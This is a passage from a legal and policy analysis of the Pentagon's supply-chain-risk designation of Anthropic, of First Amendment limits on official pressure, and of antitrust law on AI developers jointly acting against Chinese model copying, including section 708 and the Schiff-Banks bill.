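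Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The judges were partly describing Claude at different stages, before and after installation. The evidence before Lin was that Anthropic couldn't change or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The majority in Washington reasonably worried about what Anthropic might build into a model beforehand, since training can make a model refuse a task. But the Pentagon tests each new model and decides whether to install it. Those controls seem a more proportionate answer than a designation, at least for the models the military already had.

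The majority's reading would give the Pentagon power over many other companies. Anthropic said in its 13 October petition for a rehearing that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could cover every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Even this broad reading would not obviously cover a developer that merely refused to join a boycott of a Chinese company. Selling to that company wouldn't change how the Pentagon's copy of a model works, so officials would have to argue that the customer relationship itself made the product unsafe.

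### The position in late November

The government opposed the rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

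For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, and Lin's decision against the wider measures also stands. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked move to other suppliers. In November, Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for war or supply-chain activities.

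He also said that Anthropic would not allow its software to be used for battlefield management or weapons development. His list is considerably longer than the two restrictions in the California record. He may have had other terms in mind, but his remarks are a poor summary of the two sides' dispute in February.

### Was it a boycott of a domestic rival?

Hegseth's announcement comes closest to enlisting American companies against a domestic developer. He ordered a large group of private companies to stop dealing with Anthropic, which would have lost customers and perhaps suppliers as a result. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell cloud services to the military, so the announcement, read literally, would have made them choose between the two. Lin called it a "secondary boycott", meaning pressure on a company through the businesses that deal with it.

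The case fits the definition less well in two ways. The contractors did not have to coordinate with one another, so in this respect the announcement resembled an ordinary regulation. The government also wanted to make Anthropic give in or suffer for refusing, rather than to slow its research. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's technology on its own terms, and the government kept discussing the Mythos model with the company after the designation.

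The announcement therefore counts as an attempted order to isolate a domestic developer, but only loosely as coordinated pressure on a rival project. It lasted 27 days, until Lin's injunction. The formal designations are much weaker examples because they cover only what goes into the Pentagon's own systems and contracts. There is no public evidence that officials asked OpenAI or Google to act against Anthropic, and OpenAI's decision to sell to the Pentagon can be explained without such a request.

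The dispute could still influence companies that received no order. Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic. Making an example of one company is meant to frighten others, and a developer that later receives a polite request from the same officials will probably remember the dispute.

### When a request becomes a threat

The First Amendment allows officials to argue, criticise and persuade, but it forbids them to suppress speech by threatening people. The Supreme Court applied that rule to informal pressure in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of publications it considered objectionable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited a distributor to ask what had been done about the lists. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone itself,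 but the Court held that its pressure amounted to unconstitutional censorship.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) involved something closer to a boycott. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's top financial regulator, had privately offered to be lenient about an insurer's legal violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that these facts, if true, would violate the First Amendment, because an official can't punish an organisation's speech by coercing the companies it depends on. The decision also shows that an offer of leniency can be coercive, since it implies harsher treatment for a company that declines.

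Suppose a Pentagon official asks an AI lab to join its competitors in refusing to serve another developer, then mentions that the lab's contract is up for renewal next month. He never says that the two are connected. Courts would weigh together his words and tone, his power over the contract, how the lab understood him, and whether he referred to a harmful consequence, so careful wording wouldn't necessarily protect him.

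The same request would look more like persuasion if it came from a White House science adviser with no say over the contract. It would be more threatening if he said he had already spoken to the contracting officer. An official can also turn an innocent request into a threat later, for example by cancelling the contract of the first company that refuses and letting the other companies find out.

But to win a First Amendment case, the lab must prove more than a threat. It must also show that the official was trying to punish or suppress speech, or to force someone to speak. If he wanted to stop a Chinese company from copying American models, the boycott would mainly concern commercial conduct, and *Vullo* would be of limited help. The lab might have better arguments under procurement law, or under the due process rules that helped Anthropic in California.

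The First Amendment claim would be much stronger if the target were an American developer that had criticised the administration. The official would be using the lab to punish the target's speech, much as the NRA said Vullo had used insurers. The lab would also have its own speech claim if the official demanded that it publicly accuse the target, or cancelled the lab's contract because the lab complained to the press.

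### Why standing is hard to prove

A plaintiff in federal court must have standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown that particular officials caused particular removals, or that the same thing was likely to happen to them again. The platforms had moderated such posts before the officials approached them and had their own reasons to continue.

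AI companies also have their own reasons to act against a rival. For example, a cloud provider might stop hosting Moonshot's Kimi model after a call from the Commerce Department, leaving an American startup without the service. The provider might say that its customers had become nervous or that Kimi no longer made enough money. To get an injunction, the startup would need evidence that the call caused the provider's decision and that officials were likely to interfere again. The government and the provider would have most of that evidence, and neither would be eager to share it.

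Moonshot itself would have an even weaker free speech claim. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A Chinese company with business in the United States may still have due process rights. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit found that Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, had a protected interest when the Pentagon labelled it a Chinese military company. However, a public label is much easier to challenge than a private telephone call.

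Anthropic had no difficulty finding evidence of government pressure because the president and the defence secretary had named it in public and announced what they were doing to it. A more discreet official would leave less evidence. After *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), a company also generally can't sue a federal official personally for damages over First Amendment retaliation, so it usually needs to show a continuing or future harm that a court can stop.

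The lab that receives the threat is usually best placed to sue, since it knows what the official said and can explain why it gave in. But it would be suing the government, a customer that may also control its export licences. Anthropic went to court after the government had cut it off, while a developer that has received only a hint could still lose its contracts.

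## Does antitrust law forbid joint action that the government has requested?

Companies may lose contracts if they refuse a government's request, but the request is rarely a defence if they agree with one another to restrain competition. Customers, competitors and state attorneys general can all sue them. Whether an agreement is lawful depends much more on what the companies agree to do than on whether an official asked for it. Companies can probably warn one another about fraudulent accounts without a government request, but agreeing to hold back a new model is risky even if the president requested it.

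### Two tests for agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also applies only where there is an agreement. Anthropic can generally refuse to sell to Moonshot for its own reasons, and OpenAI can make the same decision a day later, but the two companies risk violating Section 1 if they agree with each other to refuse.

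*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements by one of two tests. Under the per se rule, they condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without considering their benefits. Under the rule of reason, they weigh harms against benefits. The Supreme Court set out the usual steps for the rule of reason in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff first shows a substantial harm to competition, the defendant then offers a benefit to competition that justifies it, and the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. The choice of test often decides the case, because a defendant cannot justify the agreement under the per se rule.

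Group boycotts can fall under either test. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), a San Francisco appliance shop alleged that the department store next door had persuaded General Electric, RCA and other manufacturers to stop supplying it. The Supreme Court held that such an arrangement would be unlawful per se, even though the victim was one small shop and its customers could buy the same goods nearby. The Court narrowed the rule in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), which concerned a buying cooperative that had expelled a member. Courts now generally reserve per se treatment for boycotts by companies that have market power or control something the target needs to compete.

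Courts usually apply the per se rule to agreements between competitors to limit output, because a smaller supply tends to raise prices. They usually judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, but these can still be unlawful. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes lost because they had told one another their latest prices on request.

### What officials asked of the oil companies

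The main authority on government encouragement is *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940). During the Depression, overproduction had driven the price of crude oil in East Texas as low as 10 cents a barrel. In June 1933 Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act, which let industries write codes of fair competition and exempted conduct under an approved code from the antitrust laws. The Secretary of the Interior, who administered the oil industry's code, told its planning committee that "our task is to stabilize the oil industry upon a profitable basis".

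On 20 July 1934 he wrote to Charles Arnott, a vice-president of Socony-Vacuum, "requesting and authorizing" him to set up local committees that would negotiate an end to price wars between petrol sellers and stabilise prices cooperatively. The U.S. Supreme Court quotes the letter at length. Arnott's group set up more than fifty committees, and federal officials worked closely with them.

Early in 1935 the large companies went further and bought surplus "distress" gasoline from small refiners with little storage, who had to sell it for whatever it would bring and so pulled down the market. The companies assigned these refiners to particular buyers, and Midwestern drivers paid more as a result. The government had approved some buying programmes in 1934, but the companies never obtained approval for this one. They continued it well into 1936, after the Recovery Act had expired in June 1935.

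A jury convicted a number of companies and executives. An appeals court overturned the verdicts, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that price fixing is unlawful per se, whatever problem the companies hoped to solve. In a brief discussion of the officials' role, the Court said that even if they had "winked at" the programmes "or tacitly approved them", the companies had no immunity, because they had not used the procedure Congress had set up for obtaining it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, "virtual volunteers" would be deciding national policy in place of Congress.

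An AI company could point out that the letter asked Arnott to end price wars, not to buy up gasoline. A developer with a written request for exactly what it did would be in a better position than the oil companies were. It would still have to answer the Court's main point, that officials can't waive a statute by asking people to ignore it. Congress has since written a procedure for government-sponsored agreements among competitors into the Defense Production Act, so a court could again ask why the companies hadn't used the official procedure. Kratsios's promise in April to "enable" coordination was also much vaguer than the letter Arnott received.

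Encouragement can still help a defendant a little. If an official responsible for enforcing the law tells a company that its plan is legal, the constitutional guarantee of due process may stop the government from later prosecuting the company for it. But a request to act is not an assurance that the act is legal, and a private plaintiff can sue even when an official has given that assurance.

### When the government's part does matter

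Companies have much stronger protection when they ask the government to act than when the government asks them. In the *Noerr* case (1961), railroads ran a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry, partly through groups that looked independent. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not apply to a joint campaign for legislation, even one meant to damage a competitor. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), it extended this protection to lobbying executive officials. Under the resulting Noerr-Pennington doctrine, competitors can jointly ask the government to restrain a rival, but they are not protected if they restrain the rival themselves, even if they describe that as lobbying.

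A binding order also changes the antitrust analysis, because companies can obey it without making an agreement with each other. If the Commerce Department lawfully orders OpenAI and Google to stop serving a Chinese company, each obeys the order separately.

Developers that comply with separate government requests face more antitrust risk than developers that comply with separate orders. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator wrote to eight film distributors proposing restrictions on cheap screenings, and each letter named all eight recipients. The distributors largely adopted the restrictions. The Supreme Court allowed the inference that they had conspired, because each knew that the others had received the same proposal and that the plan required all of them to take part. If a White House official asked three developers to delay their models and told each that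 the other two were considering it, a plaintiff could argue that the developers had conspired in the same way. They would be safer if each could show that it would have agreed whatever the others did.

Courts occasionally find that a regulatory scheme displaces antitrust law without an express exemption. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors accused banks of colluding over the terms on which they sold newly issued shares. The Supreme Court rejected the antitrust claims because securities regulators already supervised that conduct closely, and antitrust juries might punish what the regulators allowed. No regulator supervises AI developers' dealings with one another that closely. The government's testing of new models is voluntary, and no agency oversees joint decisions by competing developers to refuse customers.

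### Exchanging technical signs of copying

Exchanging technical evidence is the second safest of the four things that companies might do together against a rival accused of copying, after asking the government for sanctions. The best precedent for it is *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925). Cement makers had promised builders all the cement they needed for a particular job at a price fixed in advance. Some builders made the same deal with several manufacturers, then took the extra cement for other work if the price rose. No manufacturer could see the duplication in its own books, so they compared contracts.

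The Supreme Court found that the cement makers had not violated antitrust law, because sellers may share information that helps them prevent fraud as long as each decides for itself how to use it. A copying campaign that spreads its accounts across Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini is very similar to the fraud in that case. The three security agencies that recommended sharing in September 2026 do not decide antitrust policy, but the companies don't need their approval if they share only what helps them prevent fraud and decide separately how to respond, as the cement makers did.

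The antitrust risk depends partly on the kind of information shared. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* separates technical material, such as threat signatures and defensive measures, from competitively sensitive material, such as prices, output, costs, customers and business plans. The two can overlap because a suspected copier is also a customer. A developer can tell a competitor that 300 accounts share a payment card and send near-identical prompts overnight, but it shouldn't add that they spend $2 million a month and have asked for a discount.

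The companies also need to follow the second half of the cement rule, which requires each to decide for itself. A shared list of suspicious accounts serves as evidence, but a promise by every member to block those accounts is a boycott. The same rule applies to the agencies' advice that providers degrade their answers to suspected copiers. A developer that does this alone faces little antitrust risk, but if several agree on how much worse to make the answers, they have agreed on the quality of what they sell.

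### Agreeing to refuse named customers

An agreement never to serve DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax would be a group boycott in the plain sense of the term. The American companies would argue that it should be judged under the rule of reason. Chinese developers can train models without Claude, so it is doubtful that the companies control something their rivals need. Any seller would also want to drop a customer that lies about its identity and breaks its contract.

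A plaintiff would reply with *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), which also began with copying. Cheaper manufacturers copied the Guild members' dress and fabric designs within days, so the members agreed not to sell to shops that stocked the copies. More than 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate, and the Guild ran its own tribunals to decide what counted as a copy. The Supreme Court held that the scheme was unlawful and would have been even if every state had treated the copying as a legal wrong. Victims of copying could go to court or to Congress, but they could not jointly set up a private system of punishment.

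The case is a serious obstacle, though it fits some AI boycotts better than others. The Guild punished shops for stocking somebody else's copies. If American cloud providers agreed to drop any customer that ran Kimi, they would similarly be punishing businesses that had copied nothing. An agreement to close accounts that Moonshot had opened under false names is easier to defend, because it targets the alleged copier and the deception. But the companies could get nearly the same result with less risk by sharing the evidence and closing the accounts separately.

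### Agreeing to restrict a first release

This is the riskiest of the four. If the leading developers agreed to offer their newest models only to trusted partners for 90 days, every other customer would have to wait, including honest ones in the United States. Just Security favours allowing this kind of coordination but accepts that the plan could resemble an output limit and therefore be unlawful per se. The law firm Holland & Knight similarly suggests that a court would treat an agreement to slow AI development very differently from joint safety research by companies that each set their own timetable.

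A good reason for the delay might not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had barred its members from competing on price, and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true, because the rule of reason does not allow a defence that competition itself is harmful. The argument that "competition would let China copy our models" resembles the engineers' defence. One antitrust expert polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) said the engineers' case arguably stops agencies and courts from accepting any loss of competition in exchange for safety benefits.

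The developers' lawyers would do better to argue that a short delay protects investment, because that is at least an argument about competition. Antitrust law recognises that companies spend less on a product if others can free-ride on it, so the delay could, in theory, lead to more and better models. This argument would help only if the court applied the rule of reason, and the developers would then have to explain why better detection of copying wouldn't protect their investment well enough.

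Even a restricted release by one company has drawn antitrust suspicion. Members of the Project Glasswing consortium got exclusive access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. An April 2026 analysis in ProMarket, cited that July in AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, argued that this arrangement could break section 1. A developer that chooses its own partners has a good defense, since companies may generally choose whom they sell to. The defense is weaker if the partners help decide which of their competitors get access.

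### Asking for sanctions together

If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote a joint letter asking the Commerce Department to put Moonshot on the Entity List, the Noerr-Pennington doctrine would protect the letter, even if they wrote it mainly because Moonshot's Kimi was taking their customers. If the government then imposed sanctions, the companies would not owe antitrust damages, because the harm to Moonshot would come from the government's decision.

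The protection doesn't cover a sham, such as a baseless complaint that a company files only to burden a competitor with the process itself. It also doesn't cover a boycott meant to pressure the government. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor people in Washington refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They were seeking legislation, and many people thought they deserved the money, but the Supreme Court held the boycott unlawful per se. The same rule would apply to developers that jointly refused to supply the government until it sanctioned Moonshot.

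Lobbying a private body is also much riskier than lobbying a public one. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private standards association to keep plastic conduit out of its influential code, and the Supreme Court refused them antitrust immunity. An AI industry group that wrote a security standard no Chinese model could meet might also be denied immunity, even if governments later adopted the standard.

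### Does it matter that the target is foreign?

Where the joint action has its effects matters somewhat, because the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982 takes conduct involving American exports and wholly foreign trade outside the Sherman Act unless it has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on commerce within the United States, on imports, or on an American exporter's business. The plaintiff's claim must also arise from that effect. In *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004), foreign buyers who had overpaid a worldwide vitamin cartel could not sue in America over losses independent of the cartel's effect on American buyers.

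A joint refusal to sell Claude and ChatGPT to a developer in Beijing is largely a refusal to export, so the developer would struggle to show that the Act covers its own losses. Foreign companies can otherwise sue under American antitrust law just as American ones can.

American buyers of cheap Chinese models could also suffer. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* lists Pinterest and Airbnb among the companies that have tried them, citing lower costs. These companies would have to prove a long chain of effects, in which the refusal delayed or worsened the next Chinese model and they paid more as a result. The federal appeals court for the western states, where most of the leading American developers have their headquarters, has read "direct" to mean an immediate consequence. Appeals courts in New York and Chicago have accepted a looser connection.

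Having a foreign target helps companies least under antitrust law when their agreement takes effect in the United States. If American cloud providers agreed to stop hosting Kimi for American customers, the businesses losing access would be those providers' own customers in the United States. A joint delay of new American models would likewise directly affect American subscribers, regardless of its target.

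The developers' complaints could also hurt them in court. Bloomberg reported in April, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, that American firms feared cheap imitations would undercut their prices, and that US officials estimated unauthorised distillation costs the laboratories billions of dollars in profit every year. These claims may help persuade Congress to act, but a plaintiff's lawyer would use them to argue that the companies were protecting their prices.

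### Who can sue

The Justice Department can bring criminal or civil cases under the Sherman Act, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue much of the same conduct under its own statute. The White House can probably influence both. On 16 April 2026, a week before Kratsios signed his memorandum, a reporter asked Omeed Assefi, then the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, about the developers' cooperation against Chinese copying. He wouldn't comment on it specifically but said "it's certainly something that we monitor", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

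State attorneys general can sue under both federal law and their own antitrust laws without the federal government's permission. In early 2026, for example, the Justice Department settled its monopoly claims against Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster, but a group of states continued the case, and a federal jury found against the company in April.

Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, plus legal fees. If a joint delay cost two million subscribers $5 a month each for three months, their loss would be $30 million and the award $90 million. They could collect all of it from a single defendant, which would have no right to make the others contribute. Private plaintiffs generally have four years to sue, and federal prosecutors have five years to bring charges. The next administration could therefore prosecute an agreement that this one welcomed.

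The first such suit followed an essay that Amodei published on 12 September 2026, which called on the industry to slow the development of the most advanced AI. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably in public the same day. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four paying subscribers sued the companies on 18 September on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They claim that an agreed slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their objection that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They don't object to each company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026),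 to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules.

The suit's claim that the companies made an agreement looks weak, because praising an idea on the same day does not clearly show that four executives promised one another anything. But the suit should worry any company considering joint action against China. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* notes that Amodei also wrote in his essay of slowing China's progress and widening the American lead, yet the companies were sued despite that aim.

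### The missing guidelines

Until December 2024, companies could consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the Justice Department and the FTC had issued in April 2000. The guidelines explained how the agencies judged joint ventures and information sharing, and set out what the law firm Pillsbury calls "antitrust safety zones", where a challenge was unlikely. The main zone covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20 percent of the market, but it excluded agreements that were unlawful per se. The leading AI developers' combined share would probably have exceeded 20 percent, so the guidelines would have given them a method of analysis and some reassurance, but not the protection of the main safety zone.

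The agencies withdrew the guidelines in the last weeks of the Biden administration. They said that the case law had changed and that the document relied on outdated methods, according to Mondaq's *The FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment on Antitrust Guidance*. They issued no replacement. Mondaq's *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments* reports that they instead encouraged businesses to read the statutes and the case law. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal and later said it had "left millions of businesses in the dark".

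On 23 February 2026, the two agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026). The topics they listed included information and data sharing. Just Security reports that RAND, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and several others responded by asking for guidance on AI security. The comment period closed in May, and AI Central found in July that no replacement guidance had appeared. In October the Justice Department was reportedly considering updated guidance.

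### Deterrent or excuse?

The companies say that antitrust law holds them back, and on one reading they are right. A researcher who spots a copying campaign on Friday night needs to call a competitor that night, without waiting for a lawyer to study the facts. A company can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, but Just Security says that an answer often takes months. Felstead argues more generally that a cautious company may abandon a lawful plan because an investigation would be expensive even if it ended well.

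Others think AI companies are using the law as an excuse. Ferguson has doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, and he said the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, said that anyone at a leading laboratory who had a concern "would get a meeting". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September that his company did not need to wait for an exemption to start work on safety.

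These critics were mostly talking about agreements to slow AI development, which could protect the largest companies from newcomers. Exchanging the network addresses of fraudulent accounts seems much less likely to do that. Still, the excuse reading is somewhat plausible even for copying, because the Frontier Model Forum's members have hesitated even to discuss how to identify it, and the cement case doesn't seem to require that much caution. Their lawyers had better reason to worry about joint countermeasures. Both readings can be true of the same company, since its lawyers may be nervous while its executives are glad of a reason not to help a competitor.

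### How European law differs

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition and may affect trade between member states. An agreement that restricts competition "by object", such as a price cartel, is unlawful without proof of its effects, much like agreements under the American per se rule. But even then, the companies can offer a justification under Article 101(3). They must show that the agreement improves production or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and does not eliminate it. A joint delay of new models could in theory qualify, but the companies would struggle to show that consumers gain from the delay.

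Official encouragement is no defence in Europe either. In the *Irish Beef* case (2008), meat processors agreed to cut the industry's capacity by about a quarter, after a task force set up by the Irish agriculture minister recommended reducing it. The EU's Court of Justice held that the plan restricted competition by object. Companies escape liability only if the law leaves them no room to compete, as the court had explained in *Ladbroke Racing* (1997). However, the European Commission can reduce a fine if public authorities encouraged the conduct, and the reduction could be large because fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

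These EU rules can apply to an agreement that American developers make in California if it has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in Europe. A joint delay of the next Claude and ChatGPT would also delay them for European customers, and a White House request would not bind the Commission. According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, the Commission's antitrust chief argued in September 2026 that competition in AI reduces risk, which is nearly the opposite of what the developers would have to prove.

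## What legal protection exists or has been proposed?

An American developer can probably warn a competitor about fraudulent accounts without breaking antitrust law, but a cautious lawyer would want more certainty. Companies can already turn to five sources of reassurance or protection, all of which Congress or the agencies created for other problems. A bill introduced in July 2026 would address model copying directly. It would also protect agreements to delay new models, a provision that is much harder to defend.

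| Existing route | What it covers | How long it takes | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | One plan, as the companies describe it | Often months | Nobody permanently: it states the Justice Department's present intentions |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research, testing and some production | Companies file within 90 days of signing an agreement | Courts, in federal and state antitrust cases |
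| 2014 cybersecurity statement | Technical information about cyber threats | No application | Nobody: it explains how two federal agencies see the law |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Cyber threat information and related help | No application | Courts, in federal and state antitrust cases, while the Act is in force |
| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | Whatever an approved agreement specifies | About three months in a 2020 case | Courts, in federal and state antitrust cases |

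### Letters and joint ventures

In a business review letter, the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The department can change its mind later, and the letter doesn't bind state attorneys general or subscribers who want to sue. The department could shorten the long wait for a letter without asking Congress. In March 2020, it and the FTC promised to answer pandemic requests within seven days of receiving the information they needed, and they could make the same promise for AI security. But a letter covers only the plan the companies described, and a team trying to stop copiers may have to change its methods every week.

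The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984, requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing a written agreement owe actual rather than triple damages if they lose an antitrust suit over that research.

Three developers could use this Act to set up a laboratory to study how to detect copying. The Act offers little help to a researcher who urgently needs to call a competitor, because there is no written agreement to file. Just Security therefore considers the notification process generally unavailable for fast-moving security work. The Act also excludes most agreements on how participants market or distribute their own products, so it would not cover a joint delay of Claude and ChatGPT.

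### The cybersecurity precedent

Companies that wanted to share warnings about hackers once had the same worry about antitrust law. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC acknowledged that lawyers were advising some companies not to share, and issued a statement that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing. Woodward, the department's current antitrust chief, alluded to that statement when he offered AI developers a meeting in September 2026, according to Mondaq.

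The agencies could quickly issue an AI version of their 2014 cybersecurity statement. Courts might find it persuasive, as Mondaq points out, but they would not have to follow it, and private plaintiffs could still sue. Twenty months after the 2014 statement, Congress dealt with that problem for cybersecurity by passing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Under the Act, companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging cyber threat indicators and defensive measures, or by helping one another against such threats, for cybersecurity purposes.

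This Act is poorly suited to model copying. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, and a copier might describe asking Claude a great many questions that way. Developers would have a better argument if the copier had used stolen payment cards or broken into other people's accounts. Accounts under false names are somewhere in between, and a company's lawyers would have to decide whether each campaign counts as a threat under the Act.

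The Act may no longer be in force. It lapsed in September 2025, Congress revived it that November, and in February 2026 extended it through the end of September, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A House draft would extend it through fiscal year 2035, but Roll Call reports that political objections have helped delay a long-term renewal. Unless Congress passed another extension in the autumn, the Act protects companies only for what they shared by 30 September.

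### Voluntary agreements under section 708

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers the broadest protection now available, in return for close government supervision. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, but Congress made section 708 permanent. Suppose the Commerce Secretary wanted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to agree on a common system for catching copiers. The process would run as follows:

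1. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for him, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence or its preparedness programmes.
2. At least ten days before consulting the companies, the official consults the Attorney General and the FTC. The official also needs the Attorney General's approval to begin.
3. The companies draft the agreement at meetings that the official chairs, with representatives of the Attorney General and the FTC in the room. The government gives at least seven days' public notice and keeps a full transcript. Outsiders may attend unless the government closes the meeting to protect sensitive information.
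4. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC, must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably do the job.
5. The companies carry out the agreement under active federal supervision and keep records that both antitrust agencies can inspect.
6. The agreement expires after five years unless the official and the Attorney General renew their findings.

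The Attorney General can stop the process at the second and fourth steps. The FTC advises and monitors but has no veto.

Companies that take part in the agreement get a defence against civil and criminal antitrust claims, including private suits and suits under state law. They have to prove that they stayed within the agreement. The defence fails if the plaintiff shows that a company acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws.

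A section 708 agreement can take effect fairly quickly. The Federal Emergency Management Agency held a public meeting on an agreement for pandemic medical supplies on 21 May 2020, and the agreement took effect on 17 August. Three months is too slow for a copying campaign already under way, but the companies would have to draft the agreement only once. If it allowed routine exchanges between security teams, a researcher could then call another company's team without asking anyone first, but if every exchange counted as a formal meeting, the process would be no faster than going through lawyers.

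Officials do not appear to have proposed a section 708 agreement on model copying. They have recently used section 708 for other purposes, including an Energy Department effort on nuclear fuel that began in 2025.

### The oil agreement of 1951

In March 1951 Iran's parliament voted to nationalise the country's oil industry, which a British company had run. Iran had been producing more than 600,000 barrels a day, and its refinery at Abadan was the largest in the world. Britain organised a boycott of the oil, and the refinery closed at the end of July.

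By then American officials had an agreement ready, with 19 American oil companies taking part. It had taken effect on 25 June under section 708. The companies formed a committee that collected supply and demand figures, which competitors would not normally share, and planned how to cover the shortage. For example, they could send one company's crude oil to another's refinery or redirect tankers. A federal agency, the Petroleum Administration for Defense, had to approve their plans. Output rose in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iraq, and Iran's former customers avoided a severe shortage.

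The 1951 oil agreement is a good precedent for letting competitors exchange sensitive information when officials supervise the exchange and set its limits in writing. In the 1930s, oil companies had relied on a letter from a cabinet secretary, and a jury convicted them. The 1951 agreement had a statute behind it, but the statute protected only what the companies did under the agreement. The Justice Department began investigating the major oil companies as an international cartel in 1952 and sued five of the American ones in 1953.

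But the oil companies helped their customers by replacing a missing supply, while developers that jointly delayed a model would be withholding one. Officials in 1951 could also compare the barrels lost with the barrels found to see when the shortfall had been covered. Nobody has a similar measure for copying, so an agreement against it could easily outlast the need for it. Congress rewrote section 708 in 1975, so a modern agreement would need much more notice, record-keeping and supervision.

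The precedent most resembles the present dispute in its effect on Iran. The agreement made Britain's boycott easier to sustain by finding other oil for Iran's customers, though it did not forbid American companies to buy Iranian oil. The nearest AI equivalent would be an agreement among American developers to supply a cheap substitute for Moonshot's Kimi, rather than to stop businesses from using it.

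### The Schiff-Banks bill

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a bill to give AI companies their own antitrust exemption. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced it in the House, where it has five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics bill tracker *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026).

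The US Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six risks:

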